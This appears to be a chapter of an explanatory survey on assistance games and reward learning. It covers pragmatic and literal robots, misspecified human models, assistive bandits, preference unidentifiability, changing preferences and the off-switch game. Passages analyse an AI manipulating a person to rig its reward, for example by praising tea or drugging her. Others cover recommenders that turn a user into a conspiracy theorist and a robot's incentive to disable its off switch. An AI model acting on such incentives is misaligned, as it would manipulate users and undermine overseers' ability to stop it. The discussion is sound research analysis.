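The person's behaviour matters much more than the robot's. If she teaches, a literal robot that expects perfect choices does as well as a pragmatic one. If she doesn't, no robot succeeds more than three quarters of the time. Most of the advantage in the earlier comparison may therefore have come from her teaching rather than the robot's interpretation of it.

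Malik and colleagues began to test whether real people teach in a pilot study with twelve participants, which they call very preliminary. Each person cooked with two virtual robots, a pragmatic "student" and a literal "observer". Participants completed more recipes with the student, but the difference was not statistically significant over all the tasks (p = 0.08), although it was significant with five recipes, the hardest condition. Ten of the twelve preferred the student. The experimenters had told participants which robot expected to be taught, so the study provides little evidence about whether people teach without being prompted. However, many participants reported behaving in much the same way with both robots, which hints that people may teach unprompted. One said that with either robot she picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes quickly.

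Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse to treat a teacher as a literal person or a literal person as a teacher. In their example, a robot must learn from a demonstration whether it may walk on the grass. A literal person who is allowed on the grass doesn't care where she walks, so she takes the pavement half the time. A teacher would always cross the grass to show that it is allowed. If a literal person happens to take the pavement, a pragmatic robot, which assumes she is teaching, becomes far too confident that the grass is forbidden. A literal robot, which assumes a teacher is not teaching, learns less from her than it could.

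They prove that the pragmatic robot's mistake is never the less costly one, in any game where both players receive the same payoff. Let *U* be that payoff, with the person listed first:

$$U(\text{teaching}, \text{pragmatic}) \ge U(\text{teaching}, \text{literal}) \ge U(\text{literal}, \text{literal}) \ge U(\text{literal}, \text{pragmatic}).$$

The proof takes one step for each inequality. The pragmatic robot is the best response to the teaching person, so no other robot does better with her. The teaching person has adapted to the literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as the literal person does. And the literal robot is the best response to the literal person. The argument does not require the teacher to be a perfect one. Her teaching only has to be no worse, with a literal robot, than not teaching at all. (One pair of results in the kitchen simulation, 74% against 70% for a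 perfect literal person, goes against the ranking, presumably by chance.)

Choosing a robot for a population in which some people teach and others don't requires knowing the sizes of the gaps in the ranking, not just the order. To find these sizes, Milli and Dragan used data from the experiment in *Showing versus Doing*. Sixty people recruited on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, moved through grids of coloured tiles towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or took away 2 points per step, which gives eight possible reward functions. Some participants only had to earn points. Others knew that another person would see their route and use it to cross a different grid, and that they would get a bonus if that person did well.

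Milli and Dragan gave these routes to both robots and counted how often each one identified the right reward function. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot when both learned from people who were teaching, which the theory does not predict. That difference was not statistically significant, though in simulations with ideal teachers the pragmatic robot had done better. With real people, the pragmatic robot gained nothing from its model of teaching, even though the model was a reasonable one and earlier researchers had chosen its settings to match these same demonstrations.

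Part of the explanation is that people asked to teach don't always do so. The teaching model fit better for only 70.0% of them, whereas the literal model fit better for 89.7% of the people who had no one to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. Even then, the pragmatic robot should still have been more accurate than the literal one. Real participants must have also departed from the model in ways the researchers could not identify, and these affected the pragmatic robot more too.

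An obvious remedy is a better model of the person. Milli and Dragan tried one that mixed literal and teaching behaviour. It predicted people's actions much more accurately, but the pragmatic robot's inferences did not improve. They show with a small numerical example that a model can predict actions better and still lead to worse inferences about preferences. In a kitchen version of the example, three people want coffee and six want tea, a third of each group begins by filling the kettle, and the robot starts with even odds on the two drinks. If the robot's model correctly assumes that a third of each group starts with the kettle, a full kettle leaves the odds even. If the model wrongly assumes two thirds for the tea drinkers only, a full kettle shifts the odds to two to one for tea, which is the true ratio among the people who filled it. The error in the second model cancels the error in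 the starting odds. The example is contrived, but it shows why designers should test a model of the person by the preferences inferred from it as well as by the actions it predicts.

Milli and Dragan conclude that it may be better to build simple robots that people find easy to teach than robots that make subtle assumptions about their teachers. The kitchen simulation supports this conclusion, since most of the benefit came from the person's behavior.

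### How much a wrong model of the person can cost

Literal robots also rely on a model of the person, and that model is wrong too. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with various systematic biases and compared a robot that knew the type of bias with one that assumed everyone was noisily rational. The wrong assumption harmed reward inference far more than the biases did. In one of the paper's grid worlds, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she does not see a better one farther away. A robot that assumes she has seen both infers that the nearby reward is almost as good.

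That is a large error in the model. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied whether small errors are safe and found that in the worst case they are not. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as steering angles, there is a possible person whose behavior differs arbitrarily little from the robot's model in every situation, but whose θ the robot gets badly wrong. They construct this person by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions that appear in the data. Real people are unlikely to differ from the model in this way.

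Their other answer is more hopeful. Write θ* for the true parameter, $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred one, π* for the person's policy and $\tilde\pi$ for the robot's model of it. Under certain conditions,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big].$$

$D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and *c* is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on θ. The squared error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the average error in the model, so a more accurate model gives a tighter bound on the reward error. The main condition, called strong log-concavity, means roughly that once an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, raising θ further never makes it more attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates this condition.

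They also tested the relationship in grids and in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Ten people played the game, and the robot had to estimate θ, the position of the pad. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers changed the robot's model from a near-perfect pilot to a policy that imitated these players, its estimate of θ steadily improved, and no small error in the model caused a large error in the estimate. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one unknown number and one averaged player.

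Hong and colleagues had proved that an error about discounting changes the person's predicted behaviour by a bounded amount, so under their conditions the harm to the estimate of θ is also bounded. Skalse and Abate (2024) are much more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They warn that an error about discounting, however small, can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the person's.

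Both results are correct, because they allow for different sets of possible rewards. Skalse and Abate let the reward be any function of states and actions, which brings back potential shaping, the pattern of bonuses and penalties that leaves behaviour unchanged. Suppose the person discounts by 0.95 per step and the robot assumes 0.96. Under the robot's assumption, adding a potential of 1,000 at the kitchen counter doesn't change how well a reward function fits her behaviour. At her true discount, the bonuses and penalties no longer cancel, leaving a reward of 10 for every step that ends at the counter, compared with 1 for coffee. The robot cannot rule out this absurd reward function from its data, and a larger potential would make the error larger.

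Robots in the cooking studies don't face this problem because their designers gave them a short list of recipes, none of which includes a preference for counters. A short list protects against small errors in the model but may leave out what the person wants. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that the data single out one θ, which is seldom true, and for measuring error by the distance between reward parameters. Two reward functions can be close by that measure and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

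Skalse and Abate's own measure has the reverse weakness. It compares how reward functions rank policies and ignores how much is at stake. A woman who very slightly prefers coffee and one who very slightly prefers tea behave almost identically, so a tiny error can make the robot mistake one for the other. The measure counts this as the largest possible error, although neither woman would much mind the wrong drink. Hong and colleagues' bound is also weak. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discounts of 0.95 and 0.96, it allows the two policies to diverge by as much as 40, which rules out almost nothing. The best evidence that small errors are tolerable therefore comes from Hong and colleagues' small experiments.

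*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that a robot with the wrong β will still rank all policies correctly after unlimited data, since β only rescales the inferred reward. The two cups of tea in the first kitchen are too little data for this guarantee to apply.

### A case for the pragmatic robot

In 2026 Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defended pragmatic robots against Milli and Dragan's objection. (Fernández Fisac had also led the 2017 work.) They argued that a literal robot can leave the person with no way to get what she wants, and that a pragmatic one gives her more control even when its model of her is inaccurate.

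The blocks example is a building task with four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The person adds the third block and then the robot adds the fourth, each either at the side or on top. The person wants either a low shape, which needs both blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block gives a reward of 1, and each wrong block gives a reward of -1.

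| Person's block, then robot's | Reward if she wants the low shape | Reward if she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

Let *b* be the probability that the robot initially gives to the low shape. A literal person who wants the low shape always builds at the side. If she wants the tall shape, either position will do, so she builds at the side half the time. After seeing a block at the side, a literal robot's belief in the low shape is therefore

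$$\frac{b \times 1}{b \times 1 + (1-b) \times \tfrac12} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an inference ceiling. The ceiling is calculated for a person who makes no mistakes, so a higher β cannot raise it. If *b* is below 1/3, the ceiling is below 1/2, and the literal robot will put its block on top whenever she builds at the side. If she builds on top instead, she spoils the low shape herself. A person who wants the low shape can do nothing to get it, so the robot is *incorrigible*, meaning that she cannot correct it.

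The pragmatic robot escapes the ceiling by reasoning through a short series of imagined players:

- H0 is a literal person, who builds as if she were alone.
- R1 is a literal robot, which interprets her actions as those of H0 and sometimes makes mistakes in its response.
- H2 is a teaching person, who chooses her action by predicting how R1 will respond.
- R3 is the pragmatic robot, which interprets her actions as those of H2.

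When H0 wanted the tall shape, she chose at random between placing a block on top and placing it at the side. With the same goal, H2 prefers the top, because a block there makes R1 more certain of that goal and less likely to make a mistake. If she wants the low shape, she still prefers the side. Because each shape has its own signal, R3 can identify the right one after a single block, whatever it believed at the start.

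This works because the game is *action-separable*: the teacher's best actions for different goals don't overlap, and the pair can get as much reward while signalling as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The paperclip game fails the second condition, because a teacher near the middle gave up a little reward on her own turn to signal. For action-separable games, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that R3 and H2 form an optimal pair and that no further levels of reasoning are needed. Their algorithm checks whether a game is action-separable, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has.

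The theorem is about a person who teaches. The paper doesn't report what happens when she doesn't teach, but we can work it out from the payoff table with simple arithmetic. Suppose *b* = 0.2 and people really want the low shape 20% of the time.

The pragmatic robot responds to a block at the side with another at the side, because it takes the first as a signal for the low shape. It also responds to a block on top with one at the side, which completes the tall shape. With a teaching person it always earns 2. A literal person who wants the low shape gets 2 as well. If she wants the tall shape, she builds at the side half the time and gets nothing, so she averages 1. Overall, that comes to

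$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2.$$

The literal robot always completes the tall shape. It earns 2 from the 80% of people who want that shape and nothing from the rest, so it averages 1.6 whether or not people teach.

| | Teaching person | Literal person |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |

These numbers fit Milli and Dragan's ranking. If a fraction *q* of people teach, the pragmatic robot earns 1.2 + 0.8*q*, which exceeds 1.6 only when *q* is more than one half. In the tile experiment, the teaching model was the better fit for 70% of the people asked to teach and about 10% of the others. If the same proportions held here, the pragmatic robot would be the better choice for users who know they are teaching, and the literal robot would be better for everyone else.

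The break-even point depends heavily on the robot's starting belief. For any *b* below 1/3, the pragmatic robot is better on average when

$$q > \frac{1-3b}{1-b}.$$

This is 78% at *b* = 0.1 but 14% at *b* = 0.3. When *b* is above 1/3, the two robots behave identically. The choice between them matters most when the robot starts with a fairly confident estimate of what people want, and then the literal robot does better unless most people teach.

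But an average may not show which people a robot fails. The literal robot fails everyone who wants the low shape, however hard they try to teach it. The pragmatic robot fails some of the people who want the tall shape, and any of them could have prevented this by building on top, without giving anything up. Someone who values people's control over the robot may reasonably prefer the pragmatic one even where it earns less reward, although that control is useful only to people who know the signal exists.

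People are unlikely to discover it by the reasoning that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe. H2 prefers the top for the tall shape only because R1 sometimes makes mistakes. If R1 is noisily rational with a β of 1, building on top is worth 0.44 more to her on average. If R1's β is 10, the advantage shrinks to about 0.0025, because R1, the literal robot, almost never makes mistakes. A noisily rational person with a β of 5 would then build on top 50.3% of the time, which is too close to chance to teach the robot much. This problem does not arise in the theorem because it assumes a perfectly rational person, who acts on any advantage, however small.

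The paper's only test is a simulation of this two-shape task. The simulation doesn't show what happens when one action is the best signal for several goals, which could easily occur with more shapes than moves. It also had no human subjects, so nobody yet knows how many people would put the block on top.

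## A person who is still learning what she likes

In all the games so far, the person knew θ from the start, but real people often have to learn it. Someone who buys an unfamiliar coffee doesn't know how much she will enjoy it until she tries it, so her requests in the first week depend on what she has tried as well as on what she likes. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) modelled a robot that helps a person while she is learning what she likes.

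Their model builds on the *multi-armed bandit*, a standard problem about learning by trial and error that takes its name from slot machines. A player faces several arms. Each pays out at random around an average that never changes, and the player doesn't know the averages. If she keeps pulling the arm that has paid best so far, she may miss a better one, but trying the others may cost her reward now. Write μ* for the average payoff of the best arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ for that of the arm pulled in round *t*. Her regret after *T* rounds is

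$$\bar{R}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}).$$

In the assistive version, θ fixes how each arm pays, and a person and a robot play each round together:

1. The person asks for an arm, based on the earlier pulls and their payoffs.
2. The robot sees her request and pulls an arm, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees which arm the robot pulled and what it paid. The robot never sees the payoff.

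Neither the person nor the robot knows θ at the start. The person can learn it only from the payoffs she receives, and the robot chooses which arms to pull.

### When the robot can help

Helping would be easy if she already knew what she liked. Suppose she asks for coffee on 88% of mornings and tea on 12%, like the noisily rational coffee drinker with a β of 2. A robot that serves whatever she has requested most often will soon settle on coffee. Chan and colleagues prove that its expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. If $f^*$ is how often she asks for the best arm and $f_i$ how often she asks for arm *i*, the limit is

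$$\sum_{i} \frac{\mu^* - \mu_i}{(\sqrt{f^*} - \sqrt{f_i})^2},$$

where the sum runs over the worse arms. If coffee is worth 1 and tea 0, this comes to less than three cups of coffee in a lifetime. In an ordinary bandit problem, by contrast, no strategy can keep regret from growing at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Helping a learner is at least as hard as that, because the robot has no more information than a player who sees the payoffs.

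The same robot can fail badly with someone who is still learning. Suppose tea gives her a good cup 60% of the time, which she knows, and the new coffee does so 80% of the time, which she doesn't. She always asks for the drink with the better average so far, and she tries coffee first. One time in five, that first cup is bad, so she asks for tea the next day. She asks for tea again on the third morning, because even a good cup of coffee on the second would only have raised coffee's average to 0.5. Tea is now ahead by two requests to one, so the robot serves only tea from then on, and she never gets the evidence that would change her mind. Chan and colleagues prove that in a similar two-armed problem, this pairing of person and robot can be *inconsistent*, meaning that average regret per round does not fall to zero.

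A better robot makes her try every drink, so she doesn't need to explore at all herself. It might serve coffee on the 10th, 100th and 1,000th mornings and so on, and follow a similar schedule for each of the other drinks. On the remaining mornings it would serve the drink she has requested most. She then keeps trying every drink indefinitely, though the share of mornings spent on experiments shrinks towards zero. Her average reward from each drink approaches the true average, and her requests come to favour the best drink. Chan and colleagues prove that this pairing of person and robot is consistent as long as she requests the drink with the highest average to date more often than any other.

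### Why a worse learner can be easier to help

Consistency is not a measure of how much reward the pair loses along the way. Chan and colleagues show that a person who learns better by herself doesn't always lose less reward with a robot's help. Their main example is *win-stay-lose-shift*, in which the person asks for the same drink again after a good cup and a different one after a bad cup.

This is a poor way to choose drinks. With the coffee and tea above, she switches from coffee after 20% of cups and from tea after 40%, so in the long run she will keep drinking tea on a third of mornings. But because she asks for the same drink after a good cup and a different one after a bad cup, the robot can infer every payoff and follow the best bandit strategy instead of treating her requests as orders. A more sophisticated learner weighs all her past cups, so one request may reveal little about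 the last cup.

A general result puts a minimum on how informative her requests must be. If there are *N* arms, each equally likely to be the best, and the robot is to pick a wrong one with probability at most *f*, her requests must carry at least

$$(1 - f)\log_2 N - 1$$

bits of information about which arm is best. With 16 drinks and an error rate of 10%, that is 2.6 bits.

To test these results, Chan and colleagues simulated games of 50 rounds with four arms that each gave a reward of either 1 or 0. They trained a neural network to assist each of several artificial learners, then measured how much the assistance changed the learner's total reward.

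| How the simulated person learns | Robot knows her strategy | Robot assumes she already knows what she likes |
|---|---|---|
| Usually asks for the best average so far, sometimes for a random arm | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling: asks for each arm as often as she thinks it is the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit: goes by an optimistic estimate of each arm, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
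| Gittins index: close to the best possible strategy for someone alone | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With help, the win-stay-lose-shift player's regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. The Gittins player did slightly worse with help because the training found only approximately optimal robots. A robot that always obeyed her would have left her regret unchanged. Across twelve strategies, the more a player's first five requests revealed about the best arm, the lower the regret with assistance (correlation −0.82).

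The right-hand column shows the results when the robot ignores that she is learning. In four cases out of five, she would have been better off without the robot. For three of these learners, a robot with the wrong assumption assigned a lower probability to the true payoffs after five requests than it had before the first. Assuming the wrong kind of learning can also do harm. The robot trained for the first learner in the table also helped the next three, but no robot trained for another kind of learner helped the first.

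Chan and colleagues also tried a version in which the robot moves first and either pulls an arm itself or lets the person pull one. The trained robot began by pulling arms evenly, which let her find out what she liked. Then it let her choose while it observed, and for the remaining rounds it pulled the arm it estimated she liked best. A robot trained with someone who already knew θ skipped the first stage. Win-stay-lose-shift was less attractive here because the robot observed only requests that were carried out, so each informative request for a bad arm used up a pull.

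The learners were all short programs. Lawrence Chan, the first author, later made this a main criticism in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*. He still thinks the core idea is good, and he considers the main result to be that a robot fails when it ignores the person's learning. But he worries that the setting may be too simple to be interesting, and he now finds it pretty obvious that an informative person can be easier to help than a skilled one. He thinks a simple application to real human data would have been more valuable than most of the other theorems. He also says it is far from clear how to build a model of human learning into a practical algorithm, a problem the paper avoided by training neural networks in simulation.

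Some evidence from real people comes from a different arrangement, in which an artificial agent makes suggestions. Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, found that people could do much better with an agent slightly more skilled than they were, and much worse with one that was equally skilled. They also suggest that people explore in different ways and might do better with an agent that explores the way they do. Such variation would be a problem for a robot whose help depends on knowing the person's strategy.

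### Wants and errors that fit the same behaviour

A person may also misjudge the payoffs she has seen. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) models a bandit player who perceives each arm's average payoff in a distorted, risk-averse way, and presents an algorithm that corrects for this. To make that correction, a robot must know whether a person's choices reflect a bias or a preference. If she avoids a drink that is usually wonderful and occasionally awful, she may be misjudging the odds, or she may dislike the awful experiences enough that avoiding the drink makes sense.

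Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never settle such questions. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all her rationality and all her biases. Her policy is

$$\pi = p(R).$$

Even if the robot knows π perfectly, including what she would do in situations that never arise, it has to infer both her reward function and her planner from it. For any reward function, some planner produces exactly her policy. This goes beyond the ambiguity that remains when people are rational, and watching her in more environments might not remove it. Ten coffees in a row were evidence against indifference earlier only because the robot assumed a noisily rational planner. They are no longer evidence against it if the robot also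 considers a planner that makes coffee purely out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker hand as an example. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, so she has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls.

| | What Alice wants | How she judges Bob's hand | What she expects | What she does |
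|---|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | To win money | By the odds of the cards | To win | Calls |
| Second explanation | To flatter Bob by letting him win | By his confidence | To lose | Calls |

The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand. Alice's mistake is ignoring Bob's behaviour under the first explanation and ignoring the odds under the second. To tell the two apart, an observer could watch her play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would work in practice for a human Alice, but only because observers already assume a lot about how people reason.

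The natural remedy is Occam's razor, a preference for the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward together. Unfortunately, some of the shortest explanations are absurd:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her actual behaviour whatever the reward.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
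- She wants to avoid exactly what she does at each moment, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any explanation of her policy contains enough information to generate that policy, so none can be much shorter than a description of the policy itself. Absurd explanations add only a few lines to that description. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible explanation must add much more, such as how far an irrelevant number can raise the price she will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. They point to the variety of human judgments about what is rational and the long failure to find a simple theory of it.

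A related result does not depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of the reward in the correct explanation and have the planner reverse it back before planning, the behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer. So even if a preference for simplicity ruled out the absurd explanations, it could not distinguish what she wants from the exact opposite. Both results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which any given explanation is short.

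They conclude that the robot needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasoning well, which no observation can supply. People must share some of these assumptions already, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) investigates two candidates. The robot can first watch people in tasks where it knows the reward, learn their biases, and assume they have the same biases in new tasks. Or it can assume that people act nearly optimally and learn only how they depart from that. Either assumption may be reasonable, but the first requires someone to supply the known rewards, and under the second the robot would misread anyone who is bad at the task.

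CIRL avoids the problem by fixing the planner in advance. The theorem shows that a robot that considered every planner could not discover a better assumption about people from behaviour alone, but it does not show that CIRL's assumption is bad.

### Can the robot steer what it learns?

If the robot's estimate of θ depends on what the person does, and the robot can influence what she does, the robot might seem able to choose its own goal. Stuart Armstrong (2016) raised this objection to CIRL in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, arguing that a robot that could predict and manipulate people would force them to confirm whichever reward function was easiest to maximise.

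Jessica Taylor replied that CIRL treats the true reward function as a historical fact. In her example, a robot thinks there is a 40% chance that a man likes heroin. The drug is worth 5 to him if he does and −5 if he doesn't, and the robot expects him to report his preference correctly 80% of the time, drugged or not. Giving him heroin has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1 and yields no extra information, so the robot doesn't do it. Paul Christiano added the general principle. As long as θ is fixed before the robot first acts, no action can shift the robot's belief in a direction that it could have predicted. In symbols,

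$$\sum_{a^H} P(a^H \mid a^R)\; P(\theta \mid a^H, a^R) = P(\theta).$$

In the first kitchen, the robot expected its belief that she preferred coffee to rise from 0.5 to 0.88 or fall to 0.12 with equal probability, which averages 0.5. If it forced her to say "tea", it would learn nothing, because it would know that she would have said so whatever she liked. Christiano argued that if the robot didn't realise it was influencing her answer, it would have no reason to try to influence it.

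The principle matters for other designs too. *Why we want unbiased learning processes* argues that an agent without it can follow a strictly dominated policy, meaning another available policy is certain to do better.

Armstrong answered that θ can be fixed and still be wrong in a way that rewards manipulation. Suppose the woman asks for tea whenever the robot praises it, and for coffee otherwise. A robot that assumes she is perfectly rational has to explain both requests by her reward. It may conclude that tea is worth 1 to her after praise and coffee is worth 1 without it. If the effort of making coffee reduces the robot's reward by 0.4 and that of making tea by 0.1, the robot will get 0.9 by praising tea and 0.6 by keeping quiet, so it praises tea. It has not changed θ or broken Christiano's rule, but if praise merely overrides her judgment, it has talked her out of the drink she wanted.

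*Biased reward-learning in CIRL* develops the same argument for a robot that can trick or drug a person in its first move. In practice, the robot chooses her reward function, though formally it does not. One reader replied that CIRL may be unable to represent manipulation, because both players see the whole state of the world. That state therefore cannot include the person's hidden state of mind, so the robot has nothing to manipulate.

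The debate resumed under Armstrong's later post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences*, where Rohin Shah replied that a CIRL game contains a true reward function by construction, so an optimal policy cannot rig the learning. He thought the danger came from the robot's model of the person as a player of the same game, which may make a harmful action look very valuable. Armstrong maintained in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* that the problems remain, because the robot still needs assumptions that connect behaviour to preferences.

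Shah is right about the game, and the praised tea is an example of the danger he describes. A true θ protects the woman only if the robot's list of possible rewards and its model of her reasoning are good enough for it to distinguish a preference from a successful manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that her behaviour alone cannot make the list and the model good enough.

### When the machine can change what she wants

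Perhaps praise really does change what she likes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace the fixed θ with one that can change at every step. In their model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, the world and the person's θ move together:

$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

Here *a* is the machine's action, and θ covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including beliefs and moods. Besides learning θ, the machine must now decide which value of θ to use in evaluating its actions. It would face this choice even if it knew every θ she would ever have.

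In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure, which he values at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further exposure at 100. If the system maximises the sum of the values he gives each exposure when it happens, it will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks have roughly this objective.

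Using only his initial θ would protect Bob here, but not someone who started out as a conspiracy theorist. The system would keep that person a conspiracy theorist and draw him back in if he lost interest. An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows a different problem. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. A machine that serves his initial ambition will make him a poet and keep him one, even though each step as a poet is worth −10 by his new standard.

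Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Can reward making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores any objections she had earlier |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in her first preferences or make her later self miserable |
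| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the machine | Gives up on helping her to improve on that course, and can still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided the machine leaves the course of her preferences unchanged | May allow little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Limits what the machine can do, and still permits clickbait |
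| Privileged reward | That of one chosen θ | Someone must choose it, and serving it may push her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every θ she could have, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | May allow only inaction |

ParetoUD, one of the paper's own proposals, permits the machine to change a person if all her possible selves would accept the result. It allows some influence because changing people can be the whole point of a tutoring or therapy program. For Bob it permits nothing, since his two selves disagree about everything the system could do.

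Changing the story can change which objective seems right. If the system were coaxing Bob into regular exercise, which he dreaded at first and came to love, the numbers could be the same and many people would approve. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure alone may not determine the right objective. As with the argument from unknown biases, the designer has to make a value judgment that observation can't settle. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it.

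### Preferences that one number cannot express

A fixed θ also implies that the person can rank any two outcomes, since each gets a number. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) drops this assumption. Someone choosing between a job abroad and one near her parents has *incomplete* preferences if she finds neither job better but doesn't find them equally good.

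If she cannot compare two jobs but has to pick one, she may pick differently on different days. Benavoli and colleagues prove that she will then look irrational to a robot that assumes complete preferences. A noisily rational model would attribute her reversals to carelessness or to the jobs having nearly equal value. But if their values were equal, a slightly higher salary for the job abroad would decide the choice, and for her it may not. The comparisons used to train language models have the same defect, because annotators must choose one of two answers and cannot say that the two are incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues instead represent a person with a choice function, which takes a set of options and returns those she would choose, so it can return both jobs.

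Benavoli and colleagues also use *non-Archimedean* utilities, which allow one consideration to be infinitely more important than another. With ordinary numerical rewards, enough of a small good outweighs any harm. If a good cup of coffee is worth 1 and an allergic reaction is worth −1,000, then 1,001 good cups outweigh one reaction. With non-Archimedean utilities, the robot compares options on the most important consideration and looks at the second only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second. The researchers use this ordering to give an instruction to shut down priority over the robot's current task.

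The ordering is hard to learn from examples, as they acknowledge, and it can be too strict. A robot that put avoiding allergic reactions first and compared options by their exact probabilities would never make coffee if doing so raised the chance of a reaction by even one in a billion.

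## The off switch: a person who can stop the machine

A designer can make a robot stop on command by programming it to rank shutdown instructions above its task. "The Off-Switch Game" argues that this ranking might be unnecessary, because a robot that is unsure what a person wants already does better by letting her stop it.

Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay on because, in Russell's phrase, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot that gets a reward of 1 for each cup of coffee and nothing while it is off will get more reward if it disables its off switch, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself. "The Off-Switch Game" adds a switch to the CIRL game and works out when the robot would leave it alone.

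### Why an uncertain robot waits

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give the robot a plan that is worth *U* to the person. She knows *U* and the robot does not. It can carry out the plan at once, propose the plan and wait for her response, or switch itself off. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or presses the switch. Both players receive the same payoff:

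| Robot's choice | If she would allow the plan | If she would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Propose and wait | *U* | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

She is the knower and the monitor, and her decision about the switch is the robot's only evidence about the reward.

A faultless person allows the plan if *U* is positive and stops it if *U* is negative, so waiting earns max(*U*, 0) whatever *U* turns out to be. A robot that doesn't wait must make one choice for every possible *U*. It will act if the average is positive and switch itself off otherwise, which earns max(E[*U*], 0). Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* and never less than 0, its average can't be less than either E[*U*] or 0. Therefore

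$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0).$$

The left side is strictly larger whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. This is an instance of a general theorem that free information never hurts a decision-maker who maximises expected value. Here, the information is whether *U* is above or below zero.

Suppose the robot plans to clear some old tins off a kitchen shelf. The plan is worth +10 if the person wants them gone and −10 if she is saving them, and the robot gives these probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Acting at once is therefore worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the robot waits for her decision and she never makes mistakes, she lets it go ahead in the first case, for 10, and stops it in the second, for 0, so waiting is worth 6 on average. Waiting is still better when the robot is 99% sure that she wants the tins gone, but only by 9.9 to 9.8.

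The result depends on her basing her decision on the plan. If the switch were triggered at random half the time, waiting would be worth 1 and the robot would do better to act. The result also depends on the robot being uncertain about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the robot is sure of *U*, waiting is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational, and even then it earns no more than the robot's best alternative.

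### A monitor who makes mistakes

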